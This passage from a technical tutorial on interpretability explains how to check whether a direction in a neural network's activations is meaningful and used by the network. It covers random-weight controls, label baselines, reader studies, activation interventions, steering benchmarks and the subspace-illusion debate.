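| Vision transformer, trained | 50.9% | 48.6% |

The untrained convolutional network achieved 72% of the trained one's improvement over the whole image on ImageNet, and 88% on the birds. Cao and Wu suggest that backgrounds have less texture than objects, so more of their activations end up at zero. When arctan, which levels off in both directions, replaced the function that sets negative values to zero, the accuracy fell to 36.6% and 18.1%, which fits this explanation. A map on which the object is bright and the background dark is therefore weak evidence that a convolutional network has learned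 anything about objects, though it is better evidence for the transformer.

Language models with random weights can also produce convincing results. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, especially in the larger models, automated descriptions of directions predicted where they would be active about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. When they fed a trained model random noise in place of each word's vector, the descriptions did no better than chance, so the test does not always give a good score.

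Most directions in the random copies responded to one word or a few, while those in the trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers. A text map that colours the same words wherever they occur could therefore come from a random model. Colouring one word differently in two contexts, as in the Tylenol example, is more likely to reflect training, but a random model can also mix in some context, so the user should run the same pair of texts through a random model. Heap and colleagues drew the random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, which keeps the activations at a realistic scale and makes the comparison fairer.

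*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the check to linear probes, with 100 sets of random weights for each task:

- **Sentiment of film reviews in BERT:** probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks.
- **Parts of speech in BERT:** only the middle layers beat the random networks.
- **Coordinates of places in a small Pythia model:** a probe on the word vectors that enter the first layer already had an R² of about 0.45. Random layers on top of them reduced this to about 0.38, while the trained layers slightly improved on the random ones and were clearly better by the end.

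BERT's activations can still contain information about sentiment despite these results, because words like "awful" carry much of it and random layers pass it on. Whether failing the check matters depends on the claim. A map that does equally well with random weights can still show where the walls are, but it is not evidence that the network learned to represent walls. The classes for corners in the maze solver's first layer would fail in this way.

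Randomising a single block narrows down which part of the network is responsible. Randomly rotating all of a layer's activations is another control that takes little compute, and it tests single channels. If the grey tiles look just as meaningful after the rotation, the original channels were no more meaningful than random directions. The rotation can't test a direction drawn from references, because that direction rotates with the activations and every score stays the same.

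### Agreement with known labels

When every pixel has a known correct label, as in a maze, the user can measure how well the projection agrees with the labels over the whole picture. The AUROC does this without a threshold. Overlap, the measure used for Cao and Wu's boxes, compares the area above a threshold with the labelled area, and the user should choose that threshold on other images.

Both numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. If walls cover 60% of the maze, a map with every square coloured has an overlap of 60%. In Cao and Wu's experiment, the whole-image box was right for 38.8% of the photographs because many of them show one large object. Another useful baseline is the brightness of the original image, shrunk to the same grid. If brightness separates wall from floor as well as the projection does, the map gives the user no information beyond what is in the image.

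A high AUROC can be misleading when the object is small. Suppose the cheese covers 4 of the 256 pixels and the map has an AUROC of 0.95. On average, about 13 of the other 252 pixels (5%) score higher than a given cheese pixel, so the cheese would be hard to pick out by eye. It helps to report how many of the four highest-scoring pixels are on the cheese.

Another useful check is to score the map against labels for rival explanations, such as distance from the border or the direction the mouse will move. A map with an AUROC of 0.90 for "wall" and 0.97 for "dark" probably shows darkness rather than walls. The comparison works only if the images include some light walls and dark floors.

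### Readers who do not know the hypothesis

Readers can draw the wrong conclusion from a picture even when the direction behind it passes every numerical check. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 people and a simulated AI that sorted curves into two classes. The class depended only on whether a curve contained a small peak or a small valley, which was hard to spot among random ups and downs of similar size. A heatmap highlighted the location of the peak or valley but did not show which of the two it was. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more. For three of the four groups, the researchers shifted the highlighting so that it covered only part of the correct region.

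| Share of the right region highlighted | Average accuracy (guessing: 50%) | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Even with fully correct heatmaps, some participants predicted well and others hardly better than chance, and nearly three-quarters failed to name the pattern. Some predicted accurately but described the wrong rule. The difference between heatmaps that were 100% correct and 85% correct was too uncertain to interpret. When heatmaps were 70% correct or less, no participant got more than 75% of predictions right. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, so asking readers whether a map makes sense is a poor substitute for testing them.

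Experiments with real image classifiers have had mixed results. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested maps of influential pixels on 1,150 people and found that the maps' usefulness varied widely between three scenarios. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that standard measures of how faithfully a map reflects the model did not predict whether it would help people. Measures of the map's complexity, or of how hard it was to tell what it highlighted, predicted failures better. *Sparks of Explainability* also describes a study in which people were no more accurate with any of the explanations tested, based on concepts or on altered examples, than with no explanation.

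These studies concern maps that explain a model's output, but the design is easy to adapt. The user shows readers several projection maps next to their images, without saying what the direction is supposed to mean. The readers then predict which of two marked squares in each new image scores higher. A reader who guesses has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more out of 20 right. A second group does the same with maps of random directions. If both groups do equally well, the readers may be relying on something simple, such as brightness, that correlates with the scores for many directions. Asking readers afterwards to describe the pattern can reveal that they predicted well for the wrong reason.

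The correct answer in such a test is whatever the network's activations give, even if it conflicts with the label. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) follows this rule in a study of bird pictures, where a reader's prediction counts as successful if it matches the species the model chose, whether or not the model was right. Otherwise, a reader who knows a lot about birds could score well without learning anything about the model. Readers also rated their confidence on a four-point scale. For one method, their average rating was 2.95 when they identified the bird correctly and 2.32 when they did not.

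Using a language model in place of the readers costs less and avoids fatigue. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the language model can bypass the explanation, for instance by working out the answer from the input alone. Running the language model again without the maps would show how much of its accuracy depends on them.

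## Checks that change the activations

A direction can pass all of these checks and still play no part in what the network does. The checks test whether the scores contain information, but the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that later layers may never use it. To test whether they do, the user has to change the activations along the direction while the network runs and see whether the output changes as predicted.

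### Readable but unused

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes and found that its last layers held information it didn't use. A linear probe on a single patch containing a shape could read the total count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that patch's vector with one from an image with a different count left the answer unchanged. The network takes its answer from the class token, which by then had apparently stopped taking information from the patches. A map of these patches coloured by count could therefore be accurate without showing anything that affects the answer.

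In the middle layers, by contrast, probes on the patches did poorly, but copying one square's vector from an image with two shapes into an image with only that square changed the answer from 1 to 2. The patches seem to hold only a rough version of the count, since copying one vector from an image with three shapes never raised the answer to 3.

The way the user computes a direction can also lead to one that the network doesn't use. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analysed probes that predict a number, such as a person's year of birth. The weight of such a probe on each principal component of the activations is

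w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

Here cov is the component's covariance with the number, σ² is the component's variance, n is the number of examples and λ is the penalty on large weights. In a finite sample, an irrelevant component has a small covariance by chance. Without a penalty, the irrelevant component's weight is typically σ_f / (σ√n), where σ_f is the standard deviation of the number, so the weight grows as the component's standard deviation shrinks. With 8,000 examples and σ_f = 1, an irrelevant component with a standard deviation of 0.001 gets a weight of about 11, compared with 0.5 for a component with a standard deviation of 1 and a real correlation of 0.5.

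Emneby and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-7B with 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. They replaced one person's score along the direction with another's, then compared the model's predicted decade of birth with that of the second person.

| Direction | Error when reading the year | Error in the decade after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Probe with a penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 |
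| Direction trained to make swaps work | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The errors are mean squares, so even the best direction typically missed by about 2.5 decades (√6.4). The probe without a penalty predicted the year best, but swapping along its direction worked no better than leaving the activations unchanged. The researchers chose the penalty by how well the swaps worked on the same people, which makes the 7.1 look better than it should. As the penalty grows, the probe's direction approaches the covariance between the activations and the number. With two groups instead of a number, that direction is the difference of means, which therefore avoids this problem.

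### Removing, adding and swapping

There are three common ways to change an activation vector x along a direction u of length one. The examples use the pixel p₁ = (2, 1, 5) and the direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which points from background to object.

| Intervention | New activation vector | p₁ becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | x − (x · u)u | (0.8, −0.6, 5) |
| Addition with strength α = 2 | x + αu | (3.2, 2.6, 5) |
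| Swap with the source s = b | x + (s · u − x · u)u | (4.16, 3.88, 5) |

For the removal, the score of p₁ is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the user subtracts 2u = (1.2, 1.6, 0). The new score is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. For the swap, the object pixel b = (4, 4, 2) scores 5.6, which is 3.6 more than the original p₁. Adding 3.6u = (2.16, 2.88, 0) to the original p₁ gives it the same score as b. The third channel stays at 5 in both cases because u has no component there.

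A score of zero does not always mean the property is absent. The background pixel a scores 0.6, so setting p₁'s score to zero makes it less object-like than the background. Setting the score to the average over many pixels, 3.04 in this example, is usually more neutral.

Removal can also add something by accident. In the earlier two-channel example, "cat" has the writing vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.8, 0.6), while the reading vector for "cat" points along (0.6, −0.8). A text about a cat that is neither happy nor sad has the activation vector (1, 0). Removing its component along the reading direction leaves (0.64, 0.48), which is 0.8 times the vector for "happy". The text no longer registers as being about a cat, but it now looks cheerful. The remedy is to measure with the reading vector q and subtract the writing vector v:

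x − (q · x)v

With q = (1, −1.33), this changes (1, 0) to (0, 0), and the activation for a happy text about a cat from (1.8, 0.6) to (0.8, 0.6), leaving the happiness intact.

### What should change and what should not

Each intervention leads to different predictions, which the user should write down beforehand.

| Intervention | What should change | What should stay the same | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
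| Removal | Tasks that need the property get worse | Unrelated tasks | Changes of equal length along random directions |
| Addition | The output shows more of the property as α grows, and less when α is negative | Fluency, and behaviour unrelated to the property | Random directions at the same strengths |
| Swap | The output matches the source's value of the property | Everything else about the output | Sources with the same value as the original |

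*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a well-known removal test in which Elazar and others found a property's direction with a linear probe, removed it and measured how much the model's performance changed. As a control for swaps, Mini and colleagues exchanged activations between mazes with the cheese in the same place.

The control has to move the activations as far as the intervention does. In the 128-channel example where wall and floor pixels differ by a vector of length 10, replacing a floor pixel's score with a wall pixel's along the right direction moves the activation vector by about 10. The same replacement along a random direction typically moves it by less than 2, so it would disturb the output less even in a network that reacts the same way to all changes of a given size. Moving the activations by 10 along the random direction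 makes the comparison fair. As with maps, directions drawn from real data, such as those for unrelated properties, are a stricter control than random ones.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) shows why the controls matter. It compares two models trained on both images and text, with informative probes at the layer of interest in each. In Chameleon-7B, changing a single direction had an effect of 33 percentage points, far more than chance would explain (z = 12.2). In BAGEL, the effect was −7 points and could easily be due to chance (z = −1.25). Changing 16 directions at once had a large effect in BAGEL, but the effect was not selective compared with the controls. The paper concludes that the information there is entangled with the model's general abilities.

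### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared reading and intervening in two Gemma 2 models, using two layers in each and 500 concepts per layer, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Most methods learned a direction for each concept from 144 examples. For detection, the researchers scored new texts along the direction. For steering, they added a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model answered ordinary instructions.

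Another language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5, and a single rating of 0 makes the score 0.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
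| Sparse autoencoder, direction chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, direction chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

(Prompting means asking a language model to rate the text for detection, and telling the model to include the concept for steering.)

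The difference of means and the probe detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means steered more than twice as well. The distinction between reading and writing vectors would explain this. In the two-channel example, adding 0.6 times the reading direction for "cat" gives (0.36, −0.48), which adds one unit of "cat" and subtracts 0.8 of "happy", so the text changes in an unintended way. Choosing sparse-autoencoder directions by how well they detected the concept raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse.

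The high detection scores are also less impressive than they look, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914 without using any activations.

Prompting beat every direction at steering. This result is useful for choosing how to control a model, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model uses the directions, because the models were trained to follow instructions and adding the same vector at every token is a crude disturbance. Increasing the strength made every method worse at following the instruction. In the earlier layers, the rating for including the concept also fell again past a certain strength. A user who tries only one strength could therefore miss a real effect or mistake general damage for one.

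Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut the poor result for sparse autoencoders. They matched directions in Gemma 2 9B to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball", and kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum. On several forums, these directions steered about as well as LoRA, a retraining method that had scored 0.615 in the original benchmark. Prompting still did better. They were surprised that leaving out the step that selected directions by their effect on the output made little difference. Directions that detect a concept well can thus also steer well, at least among the best matches. They still describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

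*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranks the same sparse-autoencoder directions by how much a probe relies on them and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to them. Many of the directions the probe relied on seemed to carry information it could read without influencing the model's choice, but a smaller set consistently affected both the probe and the model.

### Why some behaviours resist steering

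Steering also works much better for some behaviours than for others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tests 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, including a preference for small immediate rewards over large delayed ones. For each behaviour, it computes the difference of means s from 250 pairs of answers and adds λs at layer 13, with λ from −1.5 to 1.5. It then measures how much this changes the model's preference for the answer that matches the behaviour over the other answer, on 500 new questions. The preference moved the wrong way on some questions, and the share of such questions differed widely between behaviours.

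Two measurements on the original activations predicted how well steering would work. One is the average cosine between s and each pair's difference. If one pair differs by (1, 0) and another by (−0.8, 0.6), their average is (0.1, 0.3), which has a cosine of only 0.32 with either. Adding this average moves the activations only a short way in the direction of either pair's difference.

The other measurement is how well the two groups separate along the line through their means:

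d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((var₊ + var₋)/2)

Here m and var are the mean and variance of each group's scores. In the noisy maze example in the previous section, the direction from one pair of clicks gave d′ = 5.3 for the other wall and floor pixels. Across the 36 behaviours, higher values of either measurement went with stronger steering and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

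A user can compute both before changing anything, but d′ should come from held-out examples, since the references separate even in pure noise.

In the study's interpretation, the failures occur where a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The correlations are consistent with this but don't prove it. The experiments also measured a preference between two answer tokens, and the results may not carry over to longer text. Seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well overall, which makes it harder to identify any one of them as the direction for a behaviour.

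### The subspace illusion

A swap can produce exactly the predicted output even though the network does not normally use the direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network of three hidden units. An input x gives the activation vector (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

which always equals x. Unit h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Unit h₂ could change the output but is dormant, because it is zero for every input. Only h₃ carries the input to the output.

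Suppose the user runs the network on the input 1 and swaps in the score from the input 5 along the direction v = (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines h₁ and h₂:

1. The activation vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and their scores along v are 0.71 and 3.54.
2. The scores differ by 2.83. All of this difference comes from h₁, since h₂ is zero in both vectors.
3. The swap adds 2.83v = (2, 2, 0), so the new activation vector is (3, 2, 1).
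4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the network had received the input 5.

The swap changes the output because it combines the disconnected unit, which differs between the inputs, with the dormant unit, which can affect the output. Swapping along either unit alone would leave the output at 1.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. When a sentence says that Mary and John went to a store and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model correctly predicts "Mary", using information about which name came first. The researchers used distributed alignment search, the method that trains a direction to make swaps work, to look for a direction carrying this information. They searched in the hidden units of the MLP block at layer 8, which earlier work had found contributes little to this task, and in the main activation vector just after that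 block.

The MLP block has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on anything later. This makes it possible to drop the disconnected part of a direction and repeat the swap. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% means no preference and more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name.

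| What the researchers swapped | MLP hidden units | Main activation vector |
|---|---|---|
| The score along the trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The score after dropping the disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation vector | −8% | 123.6% |

(No direction in the main activation vector is disconnected from everything later. In that column, the researchers dropped the part that the three attention heads most responsible for the task cannot read.)

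In the main vector, all three swaps had a similar effect. In the MLP block, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and swapping the whole vector slightly strengthened the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the block's weights with random numbers and still found a direction there, with a stronger effect than the original. A successful swap in that block is therefore poor evidence that training made the block encode anything about the order of the names.

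### The reply, and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defended distributed alignment search, which several of them had developed, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agreed that such swaps occur but objected to calling them illusions.

Their first argument is that the test also rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, the direction (0, 0, 1) carries the input. Dropping its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. However, the shortened vector has a length of 0.45, and if it is rescaled to length one, the swap gives 5 and the direction passes. But the misleading direction v then passes too, because a network with one output has only one connected direction. The example is too small to settle the matter, and Makelov and colleagues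 themselves call the example's distinction between real and illusory directions artificial.

The second argument concerns the size of the effect. The swap in the MLP block made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a null result. They add that a 50% reduction in preference, measured on a logarithmic scale, can be trivial, as when the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 favoured the correct name by about 33 to 1 on average, and the swap reduced this preference by 46.7% on the same scale, to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues consider this a large effect for one component, since several components usually contribute to an answer.

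Makelov and colleagues also reported the illusion for facts, such as making a larger version of GPT-2 place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that each of those directions came from a single pair of facts and was tested on the same pair. Such a direction may only copy one answer. This is a fair criticism of the experiment on facts, but the experiment on names used new names and sentences for testing.

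Both groups found that the main activation vector carries the order of the names and that swaps in the MLP block rarely change the answer. They disagree about what to conclude when a swap works by combining a disconnected part with a dormant one. Wu and colleagues call this "a simple fact about the geometry of representations", since ordinary activations also vary in directions that don't affect later layers. Makelov and colleagues accept that there is no settled definition of the true explanation. They think it unlikely that the MLP block contains two real signals that cancel until a swap along one direction separates them, partly because the effect also appears with random weights.

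A user can take precautions without settling the dispute. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for the direction in the main activation vector, which carries all information passed between layers at that token. In an MLP block, the user should repeat the swap twice, once without the disconnected part of the direction and once with the whole activation vector, and report all three results.

### The evidence each claim needs

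*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can be equally accurate while using different directions, so accuracy cannot show which direction the network uses, if any. A failed intervention does not prove that a direction is unused, either. Makelov and colleagues note that the network may store the property in a second place, or that backup components may take over when something is removed.

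The table separates whether a direction can influence the output from whether the model normally uses it, because adding a direction to the activations can create an effect that never occurs in normal operation.

| Claim about the property | Least evidence that supports it | Common evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| It is present in the layer | Some classifier, linear or not, recovers it from new inputs better than a simple baseline does | A clear map of the image that supplied the references |
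| It is readable along this direction | With the direction fixed, scores separate held-out examples from new inputs better than random directions do | Perfect accuracy on the training examples |
| The direction can influence it in the output | Additions at several strengths change the output as predicted, and equal pushes along random directions do not | One striking output at one strength |
| The network uses the direction | Removal, or swaps between new pairs of inputs, change the output as predicted and leave unrelated behaviour alone. Equal-sized controls do much less, and the effect survives without any disconnected part | High probe accuracy, or a successful swap along a direction trained to make swaps work |
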